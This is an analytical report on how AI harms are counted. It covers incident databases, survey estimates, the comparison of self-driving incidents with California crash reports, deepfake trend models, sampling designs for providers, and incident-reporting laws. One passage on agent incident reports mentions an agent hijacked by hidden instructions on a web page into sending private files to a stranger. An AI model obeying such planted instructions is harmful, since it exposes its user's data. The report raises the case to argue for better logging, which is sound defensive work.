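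Treating each news article as a separate sighting is not a reliable way to apply this idea to a single incident database. The 75 self-driving car incidents had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If journalists found incidents independently and all incidents were equally newsworthy, fewer than one incident in 1,000 would have no coverage. But California's mandatory crash reports contain many collisions that are missing from the database. Journalists follow up one another's stories and ignore most minor crashes, so the calculation underestimates how many incidents get no coverage.

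Abraham and colleagues' method does not account for incidents that the press never covers. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded cases as a minimum, which is sensible given the lists now available. Companies have also published too few overlapping cases for capture-recapture. If two companies have only one case in common, finding a second would halve the estimated total.

### Asking people about unreported cases

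A survey can find cases that appear on no list, just as crime surveys find offences that victims never reported to the police. The consultancy McKinsey and Stanford HAI's AI Index asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes. If the same share of 10,000 companies had experienced incidents, 800 companies would have had at least one, more than twice the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025.

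The database's first published totals rose by 55% between the two years, while the share of organisations in the survey that had an incident didn't change. But among those that had incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%. So incidents may have become more common within affected organisations without affecting a larger share of all organisations.

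These answers may also be biased. The survey excluded China, and business leaders may not know about every incident or may not want to admit to one. Companies may also have become better at recognising incidents in 2025. A survey of organisations also misses people whom scammers defraud at home with a cloned voice. A survey of the public could reach them, even though the large majority of fraud victims never complain to the authorities.

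## How a news-based incident database compares with mandatory crash reports

Incident databases probably miss most AI harm. They could still show the trend if the share they missed stayed constant, but testing that requires a much more complete record of the same harm. California has such a record for self-driving cars because companies that test them there must report their collisions.

### Six steps from a harm to an entry

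Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from a harm to a public database into six steps: noticing the harm, recognising AI's part in it, keeping a record, disclosing it, getting the report into the database, and fitting the database's definition of an incident.

Different harms drop out at each step. People often fail to notice harms that build up slowly, and victims of a biased algorithm may not suspect that an algorithm was involved. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and the authorities may suppress incidents related to terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem. By contrast, a shocking answer from an American chatbot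 is very likely to enter a database if it goes viral and the company issues a statement.

The losses at each of the six steps compound. If half of the cases that reach each step pass it, 1.6% of all cases reach the database. If 60% pass each step the next year, 4.7% will, so the count triples even if harm doesn't increase.

The AI Incident Database also relies on a small group of people to submit reports. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit stories they happen to read. A few busy volunteers could therefore change the count by reading more or losing interest.

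Different databases also pick up very different numbers of cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 distinct reported incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn that these counts don't show which harm is more common among children, because dependence develops in private and rarely produces a single event to report.

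### One entry can mean one victim or thousands

Even a complete database would need a consistent unit of counting. In Mengesha and colleagues' example of chatbots and self-harm, the growth from 2024 to 2025 depends almost entirely on which unit is used.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases among those entries | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
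| Harmful conversations in those entries (lowest estimate) | 2 | 10,014 | 5,000-fold |
| Entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| Individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe what happened to a particular person. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three describe a broad pattern. Both counts of individual cases tripled, but the numbers are tiny and the databases probably share some stories.

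### The database and the crash reports

Abraham and colleagues carried out the best available test of a news-based database by comparing self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For years, companies testing these cars had ten days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone, whether or not it made the news. They also had to report how far their cars drove.

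The database contained zero to four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. News coverage can lag behind a crash, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The correlation was highest with the database two months behind, but at 0.199 it was still not statistically significant.

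Small numbers explain part of the low correlation. Suppose California averages nine crashes a month, with a standard deviation of five, and each crash has a 9% chance of entering the database. The database would be an unbiased sample, but the expected correlation would still be only about 0.46 because of chance. The actual correlation is far enough below 0.46 that chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

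Cruise, a self-driving car company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database had slightly more self-driving car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage.

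### Agreement on the six phases

Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether the database could at least place a harm in the right phase. They define six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic. The last column shows how many months of database entries from July 2014 to February 2025 fell into each phase.

| Phase | Meaning | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record | 73 |
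| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | A steady but lower rate, with less severe harm | 26 |
| Rare, mitigated | Few, mild incidents because controls work | 0 |

Software assigned the phases using each month's level of incidents and the trend over three months. The database and the crash reports gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for them:

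**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means agreement is perfect, and 0 means there is no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement here was 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

The method made a low score almost certain. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so the software put those months in the first phase. It never put the crash reports in that phase, so more than half of the months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is a little better than the headline figure suggests, but still poor.

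The phases are also fragile when incidents are so rare. A single incident in a month is about 0.44 standard deviations above the database's average. The paper's stated cut-off for "unmitigated" is a level of 0.3 or more, but its published totals fit a cut-off of 0.5. With the stated cut-off, all 26 "mitigated" months would become "unmitigated". The labels also don't depend on whether anyone had introduced a safeguard.

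In a third comparison, an algorithm searched for dates when the average level of incidents changed. It found five in the crash reports (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024) and three in the database, two of which matched: February 2021 and November 2024. The overlap may be luck. All of these dates are a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the algorithm probably tested only every fifth month. If so, it had about 16 dates to choose from, and random picks of five and three dates would share at least two about a fifth of the time.

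### Problems with the comparison

The paper gives the period of comparison as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but also says it covers 85 months, which would extend it to January 2026. The appendix supports the longer period, because it analyses 793 crash reports. California DMV (2026) had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026, and its list includes almost 120 collisions from March 2025 onwards. That leaves about 800 for the period before March 2025, including the years before 2019, so the 793 almost certainly include crashes after February 2025.

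The database's 75 incidents, however, end in February 2025. If the researchers treated the 11 extra months as months without incidents, they made the database look worse than it was. Dropping those months would raise agreement from 13 of 85 months to 13 of 74 (17.6%), and kappa to about 0.07. Any such mistake therefore hardly affects agreement or kappa, though it may have lowered the correlation by more.

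Some of the disagreement would remain even if journalists covered every serious crash, because the two records also define incidents differently. The database includes incidents from anywhere in the world, and some are not crashes of self-driving cars. One concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. California's list includes minor bumps that no newspaper would report.

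California's record isn't complete either. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* applied the ten-day rule to cars operating under a testing permit, not to those in full commercial service. California DMV (2026) reported that cars with testing permits drove just over 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the largest operator, announced in July 2025 that it had reached a total of 100 million driverless miles across all its locations, and the following February that it had reached over 200 million. As companies move from testing to commercial service, a record of testing covers a shrinking share of their driving.

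California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out new rules, in force since 28 April, that cover commercial service as well as testing. Companies must file an initial crash report within five days, followed by updates and monthly reports. They must also report the miles driven in commercial service. This should make the record much better, but a jump in reports after April 2026 would not show that the cars had become more dangerous.

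### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues used the distance driven to calculate an incident rate. The database had 39 incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, and cars being tested in California drove 23.4 million miles in that period, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 per month, or about 1.1 over the four years, which would be a large improvement if it were real.

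The evidence that the rate fell is weak. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The rate also divides incidents from many places by test miles in one state. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still suggest that growth in deployment, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. But the raw count was flat over those four years, so there was no increase to explain.

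### What expert readers added

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine the phase of a harm from a news-based database. They propose that experts read the entries and use what they know about the industry. In a summary of the paper, they say this "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

From their reading, the researchers identified three events in California. Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, marked the arrival of the risk, and a collision in June 2022 marked the expansion of Cruise. A crash in October 2023 led to Cruise's withdrawal. The researchers match the last two events to breaks in the crash reports, presumably those of December 2021 and August 2023, although the events came six months and two months after those breaks. The algorithm had missed both breaks but had found two others exactly.

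This demonstrates the idea but does not test it. The readers were the paper's own authors, who already knew what the crash reports showed. They deliberately ignored companies' safety reports, but what they knew could still have influenced their reading. In a fair test, several outside experts would write down their dates using only the database, before seeing the crash reports.

The database also misled the readers about Cruise. They treat a collision in June 2022 as evidence that Cruise had begun to deploy cars in California. But the state's list shows that Cruise's cars had been crashing there for years, with seven collisions in October 2019 alone, compared with four in June 2022. The later date may still mark a new stage of Cruise's service.

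In any case, this reading could not have detected a change in risk, because it assumes that companies seldom make their cars less safe and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on how far the cars drive. Any increase in incidents then looks like an increase in driving. Abraham and colleagues accept that they found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. It is useful to know when a company entered or left the market, but regulators who issue permits already know this.

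### Deepfakes, where no better record exists

Nobody requires people to report deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had nothing to check the database against when they studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. They added up the stars of eight popular tools for faking faces or voices and halved the weight of each star every two years, because old tools fall out of use. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

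A statistical model then predicted each month's incidents from the stars, the searches and a smooth curve over time. The researchers compared the prediction with the actual number:

**excess risk = log(actual incidents) − log(predicted incidents)**

In their main analysis, excess risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above average for the remaining 43 months. They call the earlier period dormant and the later one "endemic unmitigated", and describe the change as irreversible. Under their six-phase rule, the later period would be "endemic mitigated", but they rejected that label because no policy has been shown to reduce the risk of deepfakes.

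Excess risk is the distance from the model's smooth curve over time, not the rate of harm per use of a deepfake tool. The curve absorbs much of any steady rise, so the scores leave that part out. The scores also average zero over the whole period, so a low stretch makes the other months look high. The lowest stretch, from July 2020 to February 2022, had about 0.3 incidents a month, or roughly six in total. Most of those months had no incidents, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have replaced it with some small number. Their choice of number could affect how low the scores for the early years look.

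A more detailed version of the analysis, with five periods instead of three, tells a different story.

| Period | Incidents per month | Excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017–June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020–September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021–December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023–January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February–September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

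Here the jump comes in January 2023, not March 2022. Incidents are most frequent in the last period, yet excess risk is almost back to its 2017–2020 level. Abraham and colleagues say that the risk may really have returned to normal, or that the stars may have grown faster than the incidents. Either way, the result doesn't fit well with an irreversible change.

The explanation for the earlier date is also doubtful. The paper links March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but says in its appendix that Roop "triggered the 2023 viral explosion", which fits a jump in 2023 much better.

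### What robustness to settings can prove

Abraham and colleagues argue that the deepfake result is robust because a lasting rise appears under many settings. They varied how quickly stars lose their weight, how much random variation the model allows, how readily the algorithm adds a break, and where the line between phases lies. The date of the main break is less stable. In reruns, it fell in February 2022 when stars lost half their weight every 6 or 12 months, and in September 2021 when they lost half every 24 months. The main analysis also used the 24-month setting, but its main break fell in March 2022.

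These checks show that the broad pattern doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but they don't test whether GitHub stars measure the use of deepfake tools, because every version relies on the same stars. Suppose the number of people using such tools rises from 1 million to 10 million and incidents rise from 10 to 100, so the rate per user stays the same. If most new users choose commercial apps, stars might only double, from 50,000 to 100,000. Incidents per star would then rise fivefold, and changing how quickly old stars lose their weight might not reveal the error.

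Many people who make harmful deepfakes probably never visit GitHub. Jiao and colleagues describe students in Almendralejo, Spain, who used a commercial app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. App downloads or visits to websites that offer such services would be a more convincing check than another setting for GitHub stars, because their errors would be different.

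The same weakness affects the paper's findings about policy. It reports that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, and concludes that platform action can work. That comparison covers three months on either side of the change, when the database had about one deepfake incident every three or four months. One or two more or fewer incidents could have reversed the result. Even with the larger numbers of later years, three forecasting methods gave estimates from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

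### What incident databases are good for

News-based databases are much better at revealing new kinds of harm than at measuring trends. Mandatory reporting covers only the harms that its designers thought of. In 2025, an AI weapon-detection system at a Baltimore-area school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Crash reports don't cover incidents like this, but an editor can add them to a database once a journalist has written about them.

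Like companies' case studies, such entries can show how a harm happens. Jiao and colleagues point out that at the school, no person confirmed the alert before the armed response.

Databases can also provide a minimum count, once someone has removed duplicates and checked that the harm occurred, but it may be far below the true number. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving car incidents from many places over more than ten years, while California alone received 793 crash reports in about seven years. A minimum can still show that a harm exists, or that it has affected at least a certain number of people.

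## Reporting designs that would make trends trustworthy

Incident databases can't include harms that nobody reported, but a provider can check a fixed sample of everything people do with its models. The other designs in the table remove errors that a sample alone would leave.

| Design | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| A random sample that people label every quarter | Better or worse detection looks like a change in misuse |
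| Old and new detectors run side by side | The count jumps when one detector replaces another |
| An old detector rerun on new data | Small errors build up over several replacements |
| Planted test cases | Nobody knows what share of misuse the detectors miss |
| Published denominators | Growth in use looks like growth in risk |
| A log of changes in policy, staffing and detection | New rules or extra effort look like new behaviour |
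| An event date and a report date for every case | Recent months look quiet because reports are late |
| Separate fields for AI's role | One total mixes very different events |
| Private matching between providers | Two companies count the same offender twice |

### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a provider wants to repeat OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and wants the answer to within a tenth of its value, or between 0.135% and 0.165%. If it draws n users at random and the true share is p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

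**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Setting the margin at 0.015 percentage points and solving for n gives:

**n = 1.96² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.00015² ≈ 256,000**

That sample would contain about 384 real cases, and the precision depends almost entirely on this number. A harm that is ten times rarer needs a sample ten times as large to contain as many cases. Detecting that a harm has doubled from one quarter to the next takes far fewer cases, since about 25 in the first quarter's sample give an 80% chance of detecting it.

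| True rate | Sample for a margin of a tenth | Sample to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 256,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8 million | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38 million | 2.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 384 million | 25 million |

Comparing two quarters also combines their errors. If each estimate has a margin of error of 10%, the ratio between them has a margin of about 14%, so a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% could easily be chance.

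These figures assume that the sampled conversations are independent. A sample of 256,000 conversations from 10,000 heavy users contains far less information than one conversation each from 256,000 people. For many kinds of misuse, the provider should sample accounts and read everything each one did over several weeks, because some offenders, like the weapons group in Yemen, split their work across sessions.

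### Sampling suspicious use more heavily

No company will have people read 38 million accounts. If the largest random sample a provider can review would contain fewer than about 25 cases, the provider should oversample suspicious use and correct its estimate for the oversampling. For a sample of 256,000 accounts, this applies when the harm affects fewer than about one account in 10,000.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has done this every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how. An image's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. To undo the bias this creates, Pinterest divides each sampled image's views by that image's chance of selection:

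**violating share of views = sum of (violating views ÷ chance of selection) ÷ sum of (all views ÷ chance of selection)**

The sample contains six to eleven times as many violations as one weighted by views alone, but the correction keeps this from inflating the estimate. A change in the detector's risk score makes the trend less precise but doesn't distort it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, while its margin of error widened by 63%.

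The method works less well if the detector misses many cases. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations are misuse, and a detector flags 1% of all conversations as suspicious. Reviewers label 100,000 suspicious conversations and 100,000 ordinary ones, so each suspicious one represents 10 conversations and each ordinary one represents 990. If the suspicious group contains 99% of the misuse, these 200,000 labels are about as informative as 5 million random ones. If it contains only 90%, they are about as informative as 900,000. In nine quarters out of ten, the ordinary sample would then contain no misuse, and the estimate would be about 900. In the tenth, it would contain a single case, and the estimate would jump to about 1,900 even if users' behaviour had not changed.

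Pinterest's simulations showed the same danger. Moderate weighting by risk narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but the margin under extreme weighting was almost three times as wide as under moderate weighting. A provider that weights its sample should therefore publish the number of cases behind each estimate and say whether one or two cases account for most of a change.

Pinterest has an AI model label the sample, which cuts the cost of a thousand labels by about 95%, while people check a random part of its work. For rare misuse, people need to check thoroughly. If an AI labeller wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users in the suicide example, it would add about 256 false cases to the 384 real ones. People could easily remove these by reviewing every positive label. Missed cases are harder to rule out. If reviewers rechecked 3,000 of the negative labels and found no mistakes, the full sample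 could still contain about 250 missed cases.

### What social platforms publish

Social media companies have published estimates like these for years. Facebook (2019) compared the method to testing a sample of air for its share of a pollutant. The company samples views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The resulting share includes violations the company never noticed and those it removed too late.

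For the last quarter of 2021, Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. At least two people labelled every sampled item, and a third settled disagreements. For rarer violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta gave only an upper limit of 0.05%. Such a limit can reassure readers, but it can't show a trend, because the true share could have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without changing the published figure.

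Even a random sample can produce a false trend if the people who label it change their standards. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. Meta could have measured this effect by having the retrained reviewers relabel part of the previous quarter's sample. If they found 50% more violations in the same material, a 50% rise between the quarters would not be evidence that violations had become more common.

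Meta also announced that AI tools would help measure violations, starting with its next reports. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), for the first half of the year, then showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits AI models that closed gaps in its enforcement. That may well be right, but readers would have more reason to believe it if Meta had labelled one sample with both the old and new measurement methods.

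Pinterest keeps its estimates for sensitive policies confidential. An older public measure, which Pinterest calls "reach", counted the people who saw a violating image before the company removed it. It left out images that Pinterest never caught, so unlike the internal estimates, it depended on detection. Dobi and colleagues found that the internal estimates were only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on user reports alone could easily have misjudged its trends.

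For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent of a view is a conversation, but most of the damage may happen outside it. One conversation might produce a single phishing message while another produces a program that sends a million, so a random sample of conversations would show how common misuse is but not how many people it hurts.

### When the detector or the rules change

Random samples are too small for some purposes, such as tracking a dozen rare crimes in every country, so providers will still need counts from their detectors. To keep those counts comparable when it replaces a detector, a provider can run the old and new ones on the same traffic for one quarter. Suppose the old detector finds 1,000 fraudsters in the first quarter. In the second, the old one finds 1,100 and the new one finds 1,650. In the third, the new one finds 1,815. The published count has risen by 82%, but each detector's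 own count rose by 10% in one quarter, and those two rises compound to 21%. Statisticians link price indexes in much the same way when they change the basket of goods.

Each link adds some error, so rerunning the original detector on current data is worthwhile after several replacements. The original detector's count may fall only because offenders have learned to avoid it. The provider can test for this by running the newest detector on a stored sample from the earlier period. If the newest detector finds few cases that the original missed in the old sample but many in the current data, offenders have probably adapted.

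Planted test cases measure sensitivity more directly. Testers who don't work on the detectors create accounts and imitate misuse, and the provider counts how many of these accounts it catches. If it catches 150 of 200, its sensitivity for cases like these is 75%, with a 95% range of roughly 69% to 81%. The provider can then use the detection formula to estimate the number of real cases from its flags. It also has to remove the planted accounts from its published totals.

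It is hard to keep the tests equally difficult from one quarter to the next. If testers reuse the same 200 cases, engineers will train the detectors on them. If testers write new cases every quarter, a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 80% may mean only that the new cases were easier. Exam boards face the same problem and often repeat some questions from one year to the next. Testers could keep half of the cases secret, reuse them the following quarter, and compare results on that half. But planted cases can imitate only the methods that testers know about, so the detection rate will probably overstate how often the most skilled offenders are caught.

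Companies need to keep a public record of changes to their rules. YouTube keeps one for its enforcement figures, going back to 2018. YouTube notes, for example, that stricter rules on gambling slightly raised the share of views going to violating videos in early 2025, and that since April 2025 a channel with several violations has counted only once in a quarter. It also publishes old and corrected figures together. For example, a software error had left about 51 million removed comments out of the count for the third quarter of 2023, and the correction raised that quarter's total by 6%.

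An AI provider's log should also include staffing, since a bigger team of investigators completes more cases. Such a log would have shown whether Anthropic started banning accounts on new grounds in late 2025 or only described its grounds more fully.

### What to record about each case

Each published case should include the dates when the misuse began, when the provider found it and when it entered the count. Analysts could then measure reporting delays and estimate how many recent cases are still missing. Where an exact date might expose an investigation, the month would usually be enough. The provider should also keep the first published total for each quarter next to the latest one, so readers can compare quarters using totals that have had the same time to grow.

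Separate fields for AI's role would stop reporting forms from mixing AI-generated abuse images with old photographs in training data, as the faulty checkbox did. The fields could record whether the AI system produced harmful material, helped someone plan, carried out actions itself or refused, and whether the provider found the material only in its training data. The form should allow multiple answers and include "unknown" as an option. Another field should record whether the attempt succeeded, because new safeguards can reduce completed misuse while attempts rise.

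Incident reports about AI agents need more detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping activity logs, records of how the developer built the system and information about the tools the agent used. An agent might send private files to a stranger because its user told it to, or because hidden instructions on a web page hijacked it. These records could help analysts tell whether the user was the offender or the victim. Stored logs would also let analysts recount old cases when a definition changes.

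The denominators should cover the same products and countries as the cases. If a provider counts fraud only in its consumer app, dividing by the use of all its products would make the rate too low, and the rate would fall further whenever business customers ran more agents. Providers should publish several denominators, because switching from users to agent hours can reverse a trend.

Two companies can find offenders who appear in both their records without showing each other their lists. In one common method, each company encrypts its identifiers, such as phone numbers and payment details, with its own secret key and sends them to the other. The other company then encrypts them again with its own key. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so an identifier on both lists ends up as the same code. The companies can count the matching codes without reading the rest. Scrambling the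 identifiers without a secret key wouldn't be safe, because anyone could scramble every possible phone number and look for matches.

Analysts could then use the number of matches in the overlap formula to estimate how many offenders went undetected. Each company should mark the cases it found only through another company's tip, so that analysts can exclude them and remove much of the dependence between the lists. Offenders who use new phone numbers and cards would still escape matching.

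### What the law collects

Few laws require AI companies to report incidents, and none was written to measure a rate.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities or, for some systems, the AI Office | August 2026, but see below |
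| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar events | A state office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

In July 2026, the EU amended *Article 113*, which sets the AI Act's timetable, to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. The amendment doesn't seem to have postponed the reporting duty for those systems, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Authorities will probably receive few reports of this kind before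 these rules start. The amendment also makes the AI Office the recipient of reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should put more of the cases involving large AI providers in one place.

California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An ordinary fraud or a single suicide falls far below it. Mengesha and colleagues add that even the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Individual reports will also not be public, although California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

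These reports are very unlikely to yield a useful rate, because companies will file very few of them and don't have to state how much people used the system. Suppose California receives one report in the first year and three in the second. If the risk were the same in both years, four reports would split at least that unevenly 62% of the time. The EU AI Act's separate rules on monitoring AI systems after release are more promising. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, these rules require companies to collect and analyse data but don't prescribe a method. Regulators could specify a fixed sample and a published denominator.

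Companies' financial disclosures are not a reliable way to track AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but this mostly reflects how fast companies adopted AI and learned to warn investors about it.

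### Which reporting channels can show a trend

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) stud 

ies incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It found that systems meant to help an industry learn often need the opposite design from systems meant to hold companies to account. People report more freely when nobody can punish them, so the US aviation regulator has NASA run its main voluntary system, which removes the reporter's identity. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

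Voluntary reporting is excellent for discovering hazards, but it measures them poorly because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to file them. When the railways copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. If 100 more had joined the next year, the number of reports would have risen sharply even if the number of near misses had stayed the same.

Mandatory reports are more useful for trends, provided the reporting threshold is clear and stays the same. Wei and Heim give the example of state laws on data breaches that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies presumably had to report more breaches after the change, so the official count may have risen even though harm fell.

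CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Mandatory reports cover serious cases that a company knows about. Members of the public can report harms that the company never noticed or would rather not mention. CSET found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had left some incidents unreported and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It therefore wants all three channels to use one standard form.

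Aviation shows how well combining reporting channels can work. An earlier, longer version of Wei and Heim (2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's database, through one main channel and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. For AI, regulators should publish the count from each channel as well as the total without duplicates. Otherwise, the extra reports from a new public hotline would look like a rise in incidents.

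### Who could check the figures

Social platforms have allowed several kinds of outside review. Facebook gave a group of experts confidential details of how it samples and labels content, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Facebook, 2019). Google hired a statistician to assess how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to violating videos. The resulting report, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), called the method "thoroughly sensible". The accounting firm Ernst & Young went further by examining Meta's actual figures for late 2021 and found them "fairly stated, in all material respects".

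But Ernst & Young gave no opinion on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled the content correctly. An audit like this can catch faulty arithmetic or missing records, but both of Instagram's nudity figures could pass it, even though a change in labelling caused the rise between them. To check the labels, someone outside the company would have to relabel part of the sample.

AI companies have recently given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The METR staff may be able to see the records behind Anthropic's ban totals, but that access doesn't make them responsible for checking those records.

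OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. The organisations could check misuse counts only if their scope included them, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so officials still have time to include misuse figures. The standards would only need to require auditors to confirm that the sample was random, label part of it themselves and check that the log of changes is complete.

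### Privacy, cost and incentives

Random sampling means reading the conversations of innocent people. In the suicide example, about 255,600 of the 256,000 users would have shown no sign of planning suicide. Pinterest's images are mostly public, while people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A provider can reduce the intrusion by removing names, letting an AI model read first and deleting the text after the audit, but it can't avoid intruding entirely. Pinterest uses its sample only for measurement and never to punish users. An AI provider would find that rule hard to keep if a reviewer read a plan to kill someone. It could make an exception for immediate danger, as long as it still counted the case.

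Some business customers have contracts that stop the provider from keeping their conversations, so the sample can't include them. Meta's estimates cover parts of its platforms that account for more than 90% of views. An AI provider should likewise publish the share of usage that its sample covers, because offenders may move to the part that isn't sampled.

Detailed figures could help offenders. If a provider revealed that it catches 90% of ransomware developers but only 20% of romance scammers, scammers would know to use its service. A provider can publish the trend without the level by setting the first quarter at 100, so that a rise from 0.010% to 0.015% appears as a rise from 100 to 150. Auditors and regulators would see the real numbers. The public could see whether the harm is growing, though not how common it is.

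Sampling is affordable for a large provider. If two people each spent two minutes on every one of 256,000 users, that would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly 35 full-time reviewers for a quarter. Long agent sessions would take far longer to review, though AI labelling could cut the total. Small providers could label 17,000 accounts instead, which would let them detect a doubling in misuse but not a 20% rise.

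Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Wei and Heim note that companies sometimes deliberately keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Lawmakers could similarly prevent courts from obtaining the labels in a measurement sample, without protecting the misconduct itself. They should also penalise companies that fail to measure, because otherwise not measuring will be the safest legal strategy.

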